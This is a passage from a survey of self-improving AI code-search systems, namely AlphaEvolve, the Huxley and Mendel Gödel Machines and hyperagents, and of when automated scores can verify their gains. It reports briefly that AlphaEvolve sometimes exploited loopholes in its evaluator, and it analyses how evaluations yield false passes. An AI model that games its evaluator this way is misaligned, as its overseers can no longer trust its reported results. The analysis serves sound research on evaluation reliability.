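That penalty helps with the final check. Step-by-step adjustment gives coefficients that nearly satisfy the equations, but a method with a tiny error is still wrong. The evaluator therefore rounds the real and imaginary parts of each complex coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer. Products of three such numbers have parts that are multiples of 1/8, so a computer can add them without rounding error. If each of the 4,096 sums exactly equals its required value, 1 or 0, this proves the method correct for every pair of matrices. Google published the coefficients, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

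Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed for other settings. In 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, found one with 47 for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Novikov and colleagues also mention in a footnote that other methods need fewer than 49 but can't be applied recursively to larger matrices. Such methods typically rely on $ab = ba$, which fails when $a$ and $b$ are blocks of a larger matrix.

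Another limitation was the method's use of complex numbers. One complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so the method did not reduce the work of multiplying a single pair of real 4×4 matrices. A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) used a symmetry of the problem to turn AlphaEvolve's solution into one with only rational coefficients. This version works in any number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) refines it further, still with 48 multiplications.

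The 48-multiplication method, applied recursively to $n \times n$ matrices, has a running time that grows as $n^{2.792}$, compared with $n^{2.807}$ for Strassen's. Theorists have had methods with lower exponents since around 1980, so the result is more interesting as evidence that a general-purpose search can find something specialists had missed.

AlphaEvolve improved on the best published multiplication count for 14 of 54 matrix sizes, matched it for 38 and did worse for two. Those two were among the larger sizes, where the evolved programs often ran out of memory.

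### Results inside Google

AlphaEvolve's engineering results are harder to check than its mathematical results. Google made the measurements itself, on private code and workloads, so outsiders can't rerun them.

The simplest result is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. A machine may run out of memory while it still has processor capacity to spare, which then goes to waste. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and $m$ the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine this score:

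$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

The sum of the two ratios is smallest when $c = m$, so the rule favors machines where the job would take equal shares of both resources. A machine where the job takes 20% of each scores −2.4, while one where it takes 10% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory scores −4.75. The first machine's score is higher, so it gets the job unless other criteria override the rule.

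Novikov and colleagues evolved the rule in a simulator that used past workloads, then tested it on recent workloads not used in the search. They report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and that measurements after deployment matched the simulator's results. The rule only ranks machines that can run the job, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but wouldn't put a job on an unsuitable machine.

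Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini itself. Training relies on kernels, which are low-level routines for specialized chips. One important kernel multiplies large matrices by dividing them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing the tile size, using half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half for testing. The researchers report that the kernel became 23% faster on average than with the engineers' rule, and that Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. These numbers imply that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of the training time.

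They also say that the work took days instead of the several months engineers would have needed. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineers' time as weeks, so it is uncertain how much labor was saved.

AlphaEvolve also found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a TPU, Google's chip for AI. Google included the change in an upcoming chip, but tools used later in the design process had independently found the same saving. Novikov and colleagues had more success with code generated by a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions. AlphaEvolve edited this code to make one version of FlashAttention, a routine used in most large language models, 32% faster. The evaluator compared each edit with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all inputs.

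### The mathematics study

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best published result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Some improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central one, one more than the previous record. On a problem of Paul Erdős, it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

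In a November 2025 follow-up, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Wagner tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, some of them already solved. They report every problem they tried, including failures. The study isn't fully independent, since Wagner also worked on the original paper, and Gómez-Serrano and Tao had suggested many of that paper's problems.

In most of the problems, the goal is to find the best possible value of some quantity, and AlphaEvolve looks for an example that improves on the best known value. One problem concerns how evenly a function can spread out when combined with itself in a certain way. Any function that meets the conditions gives an upper limit on an unknown constant. A simple function gives $\pi/2 \approx 1.571$, which mathematicians once thought was the best possible. The original AlphaEvolve paper lowered the limit from 1.5098 to 1.5053. A single example can't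 show that no better function exists, and the best lower limit before the study was only 1.28.

For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues used what they call search mode, in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that each get a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best example so far. A single call to the language model takes a lot of compute, but it produces a program that can then try millions of examples using little. Early programs tend to make large changes and later ones fine adjustments. However, the final answer may come from a chain of programs that is hard to understand.

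In generalizer mode, the program has to work for problems of any size, and its score is an average over many sizes. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode to look for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. In a three-dimensional grid with arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, AlphaEvolve found a construction of size

$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

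for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. With $p = 5$, this is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier formula had the same first two terms, so the improvement is in the smaller remainder.

A high score on many primes doesn't prove that a formula holds for all of them, so Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, wrote a proof. Another system, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The proof for four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

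People contributed in other ways too. On a related problem about sets in a $q \times q$ grid, AlphaEvolve's first sets were smaller than the full grid by only an amount on the order of $q \log q$. After Georgiev and colleagues told it that a saving of about $q^{3/2}$ was possible, it found one. They also report that experts in a subject always got much better results than non-experts, and that good advice in the prompt almost always helped, so the results depend on the users as well as on AlphaEvolve.

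More expensive models weren't always worth the money. On the function problem above, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a stronger one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. Many runs with the cheapest model beat the published bound for a few dollars. But on the harder grid problem, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. Using only strong models sometimes worked less well than mixing in some calls to weaker ones, perhaps because the weaker models suggested different approaches.

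AlphaEvolve matched the best published results on most problems, beat them on several and fell short on others. It sometimes exploited loopholes in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues think it is best at combining standard ideas in ways that nobody has had time to try, and probably unsuited to problems that need a deep new idea.

### Cloud release and open versions

Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and to all cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Customers supply a starting algorithm and their goals, much as the researchers did.

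Google DeepMind's May post, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes uses in science, electricity grids and computing infrastructure. A daily.dev summary of the post lists work on next-generation TPU circuits, a 20% cut in the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to disk, a 9% reduction in the storage that software takes up, and a doubling of training speed for one of the payments company Klarna's models. These claims again come from Google and its customers, without outside tests.

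Programmers outside Google have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. Asankhaya Sharma released OpenEvolve in 2025, and Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve later that year. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which did better than both on six of nine problems with matched settings and budgets. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine, but this is weaker evidence of which system is better, because nobody ran AlphaEvolve under the same conditions. The open code also lets outsiders study how such searches change programs, as *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) does.

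### Does AlphaEvolve improve itself?

Unlike the DGM, AlphaEvolve doesn't rewrite its own scaffold. The code that builds prompts, applies edits and manages the database stays fixed, as do Gemini's weights. The one partial exception is the prompt instructions that the model writes for itself, which change during a run. The search did worse without them, but they are a small part of the scaffold.

AlphaEvolve can also improve itself more slowly, through Gemini. It used Gemini to speed up a kernel, which shortens Gemini's training, and a later Gemini can then run inside AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains so far as moderate and say each cycle takes months.

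A 1% saving would shorten a 100-day training run by one day, and it would take about 69 such savings to halve the training time. Faster training makes a model better at writing code only if Google uses the time saved for more training or more experiments. People still choose which kernel to work on, write the evaluator and decide whether to deploy the result.

Under Wu, Xu and colleagues' definition, recursive improvement must make the system better at producing further gains. AlphaEvolve could meet this requirement through this loop, but Novikov and colleagues don't measure whether the faster kernel led to a better AlphaEvolve. As a natural next step, they suggest a more direct route, training the next Gemini to reproduce what the current one achieves with AlphaEvolve's help.

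AlphaEvolve is less recursive than some descriptions suggest. Pushmeet Kohli, one of its developers, wrote in 2026 of bringing "the power of self-improving algorithms" to more problems. Georgiev and colleagues describe search mode as a new form of recursion because AlphaEvolve improves programs that themselves search for something. In both cases, AlphaEvolve's own search procedure stays the same.

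A user could give AlphaEvolve an agent's scaffold to improve. Georgiev and colleagues took a small step in this direction when they let it write programs that call language models. They tried these programs on a guessing game and some logic puzzles.

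## How have later systems changed the search for better agents?

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parent agents without using their children's scores. Later systems change this rule, as well as which records an agent sees before it edits itself. Some also let agents rewrite the procedure for deciding what to edit.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

A mediocre coding agent can have better descendants than a strong one. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) builds a search around this observation. Schmidhuber is one of the developers of the system, known as HGM. It is also named after the biologist Julian Huxley, from whom the developers take the idea of a *clade*, an ancestor together with all its descendants. Mammals form a clade, and primates form a smaller one within it.

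What a search needs to know about a possible parent is how good an agent it will eventually get by building on it. Wang and colleagues call this quantity *clade-metaproductivity*, or CMP. If the search correctly identifies its best agent at the end, the CMP of agent $a$ is

$$\text{CMP}_\pi(T, a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C(T_B,\, a)} U(a')\right]$$

Here $T$ is the current family tree of agents, $T_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out, and $C(T_B, a)$ is the clade of $a$ in that final tree. $U$ is an agent's true success rate, and $\pi$ is the rule the search follows. The expectation averages over the ways the rest of the search might go.

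Nobody can calculate this in advance, so the HGM estimates it from the tests so far. It adds up the successes $n_s^C$ and failures $n_f^C$ of everyone in the clade, including the agent itself:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n_s^C(a)}{n_s^C(a) + n_f^C(a)}$$

This is an average, but CMP depends on the best descendant. To bring the two closer, the HGM gives more tests to agents that do well, so their results count for more in the average.

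To pick a parent, the HGM uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. It draws a random number for each agent from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\big(\tau(1+n_s^C),\ \tau(1+n_f^C)\big)$$

and edits the agent with the highest number. The draws cluster around the clade's success rate. They vary widely if the clade has taken few tests, so a little-tested agent sometimes gets a high number and another chance. The factor $\tau$ is the total budget divided by what remains of it. It starts at 1 and grows, which makes the choices less random toward the end.

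Suppose the first agent has two children, A and B, each of which has two children of its own. Every agent has taken 50 tests.

| Agent | Solved by the agent | Solved by its clade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 50 (60%) | 68 of 150 (45%) |
| A1, child of A | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| A2, child of A | 18 of 50 (36%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| B | 20 of 50 (40%) | 77 of 150 (51%) |
| B1, child of B | 28 of 50 (56%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
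| B2, child of B | 29 of 50 (58%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

A has the best score in the tree, but both its children score much lower. Perhaps its code has become so tangled that further edits tend to break something. B's children both score much higher than B. SICA, which always builds on the best version so far, would choose A again. The DGM could choose any of these agents, but it would be nearly three times as likely to choose A as B. With $\tau = 1$, the HGM draws A's number from Beta(69, 83) and B's from Beta(78, 74), and B's number is higher about 85% of the time. The HGM also draws numbers for B1 and B2, and at least one of these is usually higher than both A's and B's.

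B1 and B2 have no children, so HGM evaluates them by their own scores, as the earlier systems do. The clade measure adds information only once an agent has children with some test results.

### Testing one task at a time

SICA and the DGM test every new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as it exists. An agent that fails its first nine tasks still gets the tenth, even if an older agent looks more promising. The HGM decides at each step whether to create a new agent or to give an existing one a single further task. It creates a new agent whenever

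$$N^{0.6} \geq \text{number of agents}$$

where $N$ is the number of tests so far. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. To decide which agent to test, the HGM draws random numbers as before, but from each agent's own results.

When the search ends, the system returns the agent with the highest pessimistic estimate of its score, so a few lucky results aren't enough for an agent to be chosen.

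### The link to the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues prove that a search with exact knowledge of CMP could make the same decisions, under some assumptions:

- Only the performance of the final agent matters.
- An agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or on what happened earlier.
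- The machine has full knowledge of the utility function, and its proofs use up none of the budget.
- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification costs exactly one unit.

In this setting, the machine compares one parent with one child at a time and continues from the one it keeps. It can never return to the other, so its final agent must belong to the kept agent's clade. Each agent's CMP is therefore the expected final score from keeping it. The machine chooses optimally by keeping the agent with the higher CMP, and it keeps the parent if they tie.

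The proof is short because the assumptions remove much of what made the original machine hard to build, especially the computation needed to search for proofs. The theorem also requires the true CMP, which the HGM can only estimate from success rates in past tests. The theorem doesn't limit the error in this estimate, so experiments have to test whether it is good enough.

### How well does the clade measure work?

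Wang and colleagues ran SICA, the DGM and the HGM and examined the finished family trees. For each agent, they compared the best score among its descendants with the measure the system uses to judge parents. When they tested the clade measure, they left out the agent's own results and the whole branch containing the best descendant, because otherwise the measure would have included some of the results it was meant to predict.

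The table shows the correlations, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The weighted figures give more importance to predictions based on more tests.

| System | Measure | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | own score | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM | own score | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM | clade | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

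An agent's own score predicts its descendants' success only weakly. The clade measure predicts it better in every column, although its lead in the unweighted correlation on SWE-bench Verified is small. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each row comes from a different tree. SICA and the DGM both use an agent's own score but get different correlations, so the shape of the tree evidently matters. Computing both measures on the same tree would be a fairer test.

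Wang and colleagues then gave each of the three systems 800 tests to search for better agents, and compared the best agents the systems found. All three started from the same agent and used the same models: GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, and two Qwen models on Polyglot.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
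| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

(SICA ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 tests, because its prompts became too long for the model.)

The HGM's lead over the DGM is only two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. The saving in computer time is much larger, but it doesn't show that the clade measure works, because all the systems that finished ran the same number of tests. The HGM was faster mainly because it starts a new step whenever a processor becomes free, so it wastes less reserved time. CPU-hours also leave out model fees, which are a large part of the cost of such searches.

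When many steps run at once, easy tasks finish sooner, so an agent with few results looks better than it is. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tasks and then do worse, and this bias had almost disappeared after 50 tests.

A larger run gives better evidence that the HGM finds useful agents, though not that it beats the DGM. With 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried the best agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks. It solved 40.1% of the 207 tasks that the search hadn't used, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, all using GPT-5 mini. With GPT-5, the evolved agent scored 57.3% on all of SWE-bench Lite, just above the best verified entry on the public leaderboard (56.7%). Wang and colleagues describe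 this as human-level agent design, but the leaderboard entry ran on a different model, Claude 4 Sonnet. The comparison with SWE-agent on GPT-5 mini is fairer, and in it the two agents scored about the same.

The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a system that also uses the clade measure and Thompson sampling to choose agents.

### Ideas that stay in one branch

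In the DGM and the HGM, an agent inherits edits only from its own ancestors. If a good file editor appears in one branch and a good way to run tests appears in another, no agent has both until one of them appears again in the other branch.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss. It identified nine tool changes that had driven the improvement on SWE-bench Verified. The best agent from a DGM-style search had five of them. The other four had appeared elsewhere in the same search but never reached that agent.

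Their own system edits two agents at a time. Each sees both agents' past code changes and the record of a task that each had failed. The best agent from this search had eight of the nine changes. It solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for the DGM-style search. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. Both searches created about the same number of agents, and a full SWE-bench run of either cost about $13,000.

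Sharing may not explain the whole gap, because Weng and colleagues also changed how the search picks parents. Their system multiplies an agent's score by the square root of its novelty, then takes the top two agents, with no random draw. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets solved by the four agents most similar to it. Both searches also switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the final third of the run. The switch doesn't favor either search, but it means better scaffolds don't account for all of the rise from the starting score of 20.0% to 71.0%.

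Weng and colleagues also broke some agents on purpose. A broken agent needed 1.4 rounds on average to repair itself when it had a working partner, compared with 5 when it worked alone. They ran only five trials, but the result makes sense because the broken agent could study its partner's records.

### Comparing failures

The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM), from August 2026, keeps the HGM's method of choosing parents but changes the evidence used for each edit. In the DGM and the HGM, an edit starts from one failed attempt at one task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that the archive contains many more records that could help, and that using them requires no new tests.

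Write $\varphi(a, t)$ for the record of agent $a$'s attempt at task $t$, and $r(a, t)$ for the result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. One new kind of edit compares the same agent on two tasks:

$$E_{\text{RM}} = \{(\varphi(a, t_1), r(a, t_1)),\ (\varphi(a, t_2), r(a, t_2))\}$$

Liu and colleagues change an agent based on the records of its attempts at two different tasks. At least one attempt must be a failure, and preferably both. They call this *reaction-norm mutation*, after the biological term for how one set of genes produces different results in different environments. Suppose an agent fails a Python task after misreading an error message. From that record alone, it might add a rule about that message. But if it also failed a Rust task, and both times it stopped without rerunning the tests, the more useful change is to make it rerun them.

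The other new kind compares two agents from different lineages on the same task:

$$E_{\text{CH}} = \{(\varphi(a, t), r(a, t)),\ (\varphi(b, t), r(b, t))\}$$

In *cross-lineage hybridization*, if agent $b$ solved a task that agent $a$ didn't, $a$ studies what $b$ did differently and makes a similar change to its own code. If both failed, the MGM edits the agent from the better lineage and uses the other for comparison. The MGM never copies code from one agent into the other. Copying would often fail because the two programs may have little in common by then.

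Hybridization needs two agents that have tried the same task. The MGM therefore keeps a list of tasks that at least one agent has failed, and favors them when it picks new tests. Early in a run there are few records to compare, so it mostly makes ordinary edits based on a single failure.

### What the proof about comparisons assumes

Liu and colleagues use a simplified model to prove that comparisons help. An agent is a list of $L$ parts, each either right or wrong. A task depends on $k$ of them, and the agent solves it only if all $k$ are right. If $d$ parts are wrong, the chance of solving a random task is about

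$$\left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k$$

With 10 of 100 parts wrong and tasks that need five parts each, this is $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$.

The editor can't see which parts are wrong. It picks one from a set of suspects $C$, and if the part is wrong, it fixes it with probability $s$:

$$p_{\text{fix}} = s \cdot \Pr(\text{a random member of } C \text{ is wrong})$$

So a comparison helps if it rules out parts that work. Suppose one failed task needs parts 1 to 5, another needs parts 4 to 8, and only part 4 is wrong. With only the first failure, the editor has a one-in-five chance of choosing the faulty part. With both, it can narrow the search to the parts that the tasks share, 4 and 5, and its chance rises to one in two. In hybridization, the successful agent must have all the necessary parts right, so the fault must lie where the two agents differ.

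The proof assumes that the two failures being compared share a cause, which Liu and colleagues call sound comparative evidence. If part 2 had caused the first failure and part 7 the second, the editor would look only at parts 4 and 5 and find nothing wrong, so a single failure would have been a better guide. The proof shows that comparisons help when they point to the real fault, but it doesn't show how often they do. A language model reading two long logs could easily find a pattern that isn't the cause.

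In the model, each part is also right or wrong regardless of the others, but whether a change helps a real agent can depend on the rest of its code.

In simulations based on the model, the MGM beat the HGM when Liu and colleagues gave comparative edits a higher chance of fixing a fault, and did about as well when they set the chances equal. The simulations have the same limitation as the model because Liu and colleagues chose these chances themselves. Only tests on real agents can show whether the advantage exists.

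### The MGM's results

Liu and colleagues compared the HGM and the MGM using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, and allowed each system 200 tests and 24 new agents. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent scored 68.3%, the HGM's best agent 73.3% and the MGM's best 78.3%, which is three tasks more than the HGM's. On a Polyglot subset of about the same size, the scores in the same order were 50.8%, 77.9% and 93.2%, and the MGM led the HGM by nine tasks.

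The Polyglot gap is too large to be explained by luck on a few tests. But results can also vary between runs of the same search, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget allowed few repeats. When they tested the parts individually, the MGM scored 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization, both close to the HGM's 77.9%. Either kind of comparison alone seems to add almost nothing, while the two together add 15 points. This calls for caution, because the two may reinforce each other or the full MGM may have had an unusually good run, and more repeats could settle which.

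Liu and colleagues also tested the agents that had evolved on Polyglot on two other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks, the starting agent scored 16.7%, the HGM's agent 13.3% and the MGM's 26.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, they scored 41.7%, 43.3% and 55.0%, so the HGM's gains on Polyglot had hardly carried over. In another test, the SWE-bench agents ran with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in place of Qwen. The starting agent solved 45.0% of the tasks, the HGM's agent 70.0% and the MGM's 75.0%. Most of that gain came from improvements that both searches had found.

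### Letting agents rewrite the improver

In all these systems, people still write the instructions for turning a failure into a request for a change. DGM-H, the DGM's successor in *Hyperagents*, makes this procedure part of the program that the agents edit.

A *hyperagent* is one program with two parts. The task agent solves problems, and the improver (a "meta agent" in the paper) edits the program, including its own code. Zhang and colleagues made the first version very simple. Its task agent calls the model once and returns the answer. Its improver receives the location of the code, the results of earlier tests, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code. The DGM-H keeps an archive and chooses parents much as the DGM does. In the main experiments, the agents cannot change the parent-selection rule or the tests.

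This freedom brought no advantage on coding. After 80 rounds, the DGM-H's median score over five runs was 34.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search and 26.7% on the full benchmark. The original DGM had reached 38.0% and 30.7%, although its starting agent also scored higher on the full benchmark (14.2%, compared with 8.4%). Zhang and colleagues consider the results comparable, and the DGM-H achieved its scores without the DGM's hand-written advice about coding.

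They had more to gain outside coding, where being good at the task may not help an agent edit a program. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula a learning algorithm uses to score how well a simulated four-legged robot is doing. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the final test, the agent had to write a new function to make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

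Zhang and colleagues ran each system five times for 100 rounds, and each run included both kinds of task. The table gives median scores on held-out tests, with 95% confidence intervals.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0 (0–0.51) | 0 (0–0.090) |
| DGM adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.59 (0.57–0.65) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
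| DGM-H with a fixed improver | 0 (0–0.13) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0 (0–0.56) | 0.116 (0–0.348) |
| DGM-H | 0.71 (0.59–0.75) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

In one control, the improver could rewrite the task agent but never changed itself. In the other, there was no archive, so each new agent replaced the previous one whether or not it was better. Both controls did significantly worse than the full DGM-H, so the system needed both an editable improver and an archive.

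In paper review, though, the starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answer in the required format, not because it couldn't judge papers. Notes that one agent saved during a run imply that about half the papers in its data had been accepted, so guessing in the right format would score about 0.5. Part of the rise from 0 to 0.71 therefore came from fixing the format. The controls typically got the format wrong too, so they were easy to outscore.

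The hand-adapted DGM is a stronger comparison. The DGM-H had higher medians on both tasks, but the differences weren't statistically significant. However, the DGM-H's reward functions almost always made the robot jump, while the adapted DGM's often only made it stand tall. The results suggest that an editable improver can replace adapting the system by hand, but not that it does better.

### Does a learned improver help in a new domain?

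If the improver has learned something general, it should also help with tasks it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues tested this on mathematics grading, where the agent reads a solution to an Olympiad-level problem and predicts the grade that an expert gave it. They took improvers from the earlier runs, let each produce new task agents for 50 rounds, and stopped the improver from changing. They then measured the gain in test score from the first task agent to the best new one, which they call *imp@50*:

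$$\text{imp@50} = \text{score of the best new task agent} - \text{score of the first task agent}$$

The original improver had a median gain of 0. Improvers from the hand-adapted DGM also gained 0, so what they had learned about papers and robots did not help here. Hyperagents from the DGM-H gained 0.63.

Each hyperagent brought its old task agent with it, which might have contained useful code, so Zhang and colleagues transferred the improver and the task agent separately. Most of the benefit came from the improver, which produced a gain of 0.62 on its own. The task agent alone produced a gain of 0.10, with a wide confidence interval of 0 to 0.56.

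The learned improvers had developed methods that would help with almost any task. Some tracked scores across rounds to see which changes had lasting effects. Others also saved notes for later rounds. In one run, the improver noted that version 55 was the most accurate at paper review but too harsh, and that version 64 was better balanced. It later noted that the next change went too far the other way, after an agent accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%. The improver used these notes to write stricter criteria for the next version.

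Here too, the first task agent scored 0 because of its output format, so much of an improver's measured gain comes from reliably fixing the formatting. The learned improver was also not essential. When Zhang and colleagues let the improvers keep changing over a 200-round search, hyperagents from earlier runs reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, which was not a significant difference. Earlier experience gave the search a head start, but there is no clear evidence it led to a better final agent.

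Another test avoids the formatting problem. Zhang and colleagues combined a learned improver with ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grading program that already worked. After 200 rounds, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. The gain is modest, and the full benchmark includes tasks from the search, but the result shows that the method can improve a working program as well as repair a broken one.

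*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to develop optimizers, programs that search for the best solution to a numerical problem. One agent edits the optimizer, and a "hyper agent" edits both that agent's instructions and its own. Yu, Gong and colleagues report that the system turned a simple template into optimizers that beat human-designed ones on three types of problem.

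## When can an automated score be trusted to verify a change?

A score can support two claims. The first is that a particular output is correct, for example that a list of coefficients defines a valid method for multiplying any two matrices. The second is that an agent will do better on tasks it hasn't seen. Most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results depend only on the first claim. The DGM depends on the second, because people had already fixed the bugs in its test set, so fixing them again is useful only as evidence of how the agent will do on new ones.

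In some fields a computer can check the first claim exactly. The second is always a statistical estimate, because it concerns tasks that nobody has run yet. Zhou and colleagues make a similar distinction. Passing tests are evidence that the current software works under the conditions checked, but to show that the agent has improved, researchers need evidence that the change helps with later work. A correct fix can make an agent worse if the agent draws too general a lesson from it.

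### What a false pass looks like

An exact check of a finished object, such as the 4,096 equations for AlphaEvolve's matrix method, is the hardest evaluator to fool. A candidate can then get a good score it doesn't deserve only if the checking program has a mistake or tests a condition that is easier than the real one. Georgiev and colleagues ran into the second problem when a function had to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checked only a finite set of points. If the points are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, for example, the function $(x-0.31)(x-0.39)$ is positive at all of them but negative between 0.31 and 0.39.

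A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases. A program such as Lean checks every step, so when a faulty program passes, the mistake is usually in the statement being proved. Someone who wants to prove that a sorting program works might state only that its output is always in ascending order, which is also true of a program that always returns an empty list. Formal proofs are also hard to get, so Georgiev and colleagues often used a weaker check on their Kakeya sets. They compared Deep Think's formula for the size of a set with the actual sizes for several primes. In four dimensions they couldn't make this comparison, because there was no exact formula.

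Scores based on measured quantities, such as running time, can be misleading. A program may look 10% faster because the computer was less busy during the test, or because an earlier run had already loaded the data into memory. The result also applies only to the computer and inputs used in the test, and a fast program can still give wrong answers.

Unit tests check a program's answers, but only for a few inputs. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024 but gets 2100 wrong. Even sound tests may not cover security.

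A score on a sample of benchmark tasks is used to judge whether an agent has improved in general, so a false pass is an agent that scores higher without that improvement. Most of the DGM's SWE-bench tasks come from Django, so an edit that helps only with Django could raise the score a lot and be useless elsewhere. An agent may also score higher by chance.

The weakest evaluator is an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares candidates without running tests. It may favor a fix that doesn't work if the explanation sounds confident. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three models make five attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The average score rose from 68.2% to 72.3% when each model chose its own best attempt, and from 67.6% to 82.0% when the researchers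 used the benchmark's tests to choose. The models' own choices therefore achieved less than a third of the gain from choosing with tests.

The models also revised their scaffolds without any test results. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, while the other two models gained a point or two. With so few tasks, the fall may be partly due to chance.

### How large is the noise?

If an agent's true success rate is $p$, its score on $n$ randomly drawn tasks has a standard error of

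$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an agent's true success rate is 40%, the standard error of its measured score is 15.5 percentage points with 10 tasks, 6.3 with 60, 3.5 with 200 and 2.2 with 500. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

A comparison between two agents is noisier still, because both scores have errors. Suppose one agent scores 5 points higher than another, and each runs on its own random set of tasks. Each agent would need nearly 800 tasks for the gap to be twice its standard error, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

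### Picking the best of many

A search makes the problem worse because it reports its highest score. Suppose it produces 80 agents that are all equally good, with a true rate of 40%, and tests each on 60 tasks. The highest of 80 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.4 standard errors above the middle, so the best agent scores about

$$40\% + 2.4 \times 6.3\% \approx 55\%$$

The search seems to have found a 15-point improvement, although every agent is the same. On 140 fresh tasks, the winner's expected score returns to 40%. Pooling the old and new tasks gives about 33 successes from the first 60 and 56 from the other 140, for a total of 89 out of 200, or about 45%. The pooled score has a smaller standard error, but the winner's luck on the first 60 tasks still inflates it. The DGM's staged evaluation pools tasks in this way for its strongest SWE-bench agents, so its 50.0% may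 be somewhat too high.

Real searches usually have a smaller bias than this because some agents really are better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that takes this into account. In simplified notation, the winner's score overstates its true ability by an average of

$$\kappa_K \cdot \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

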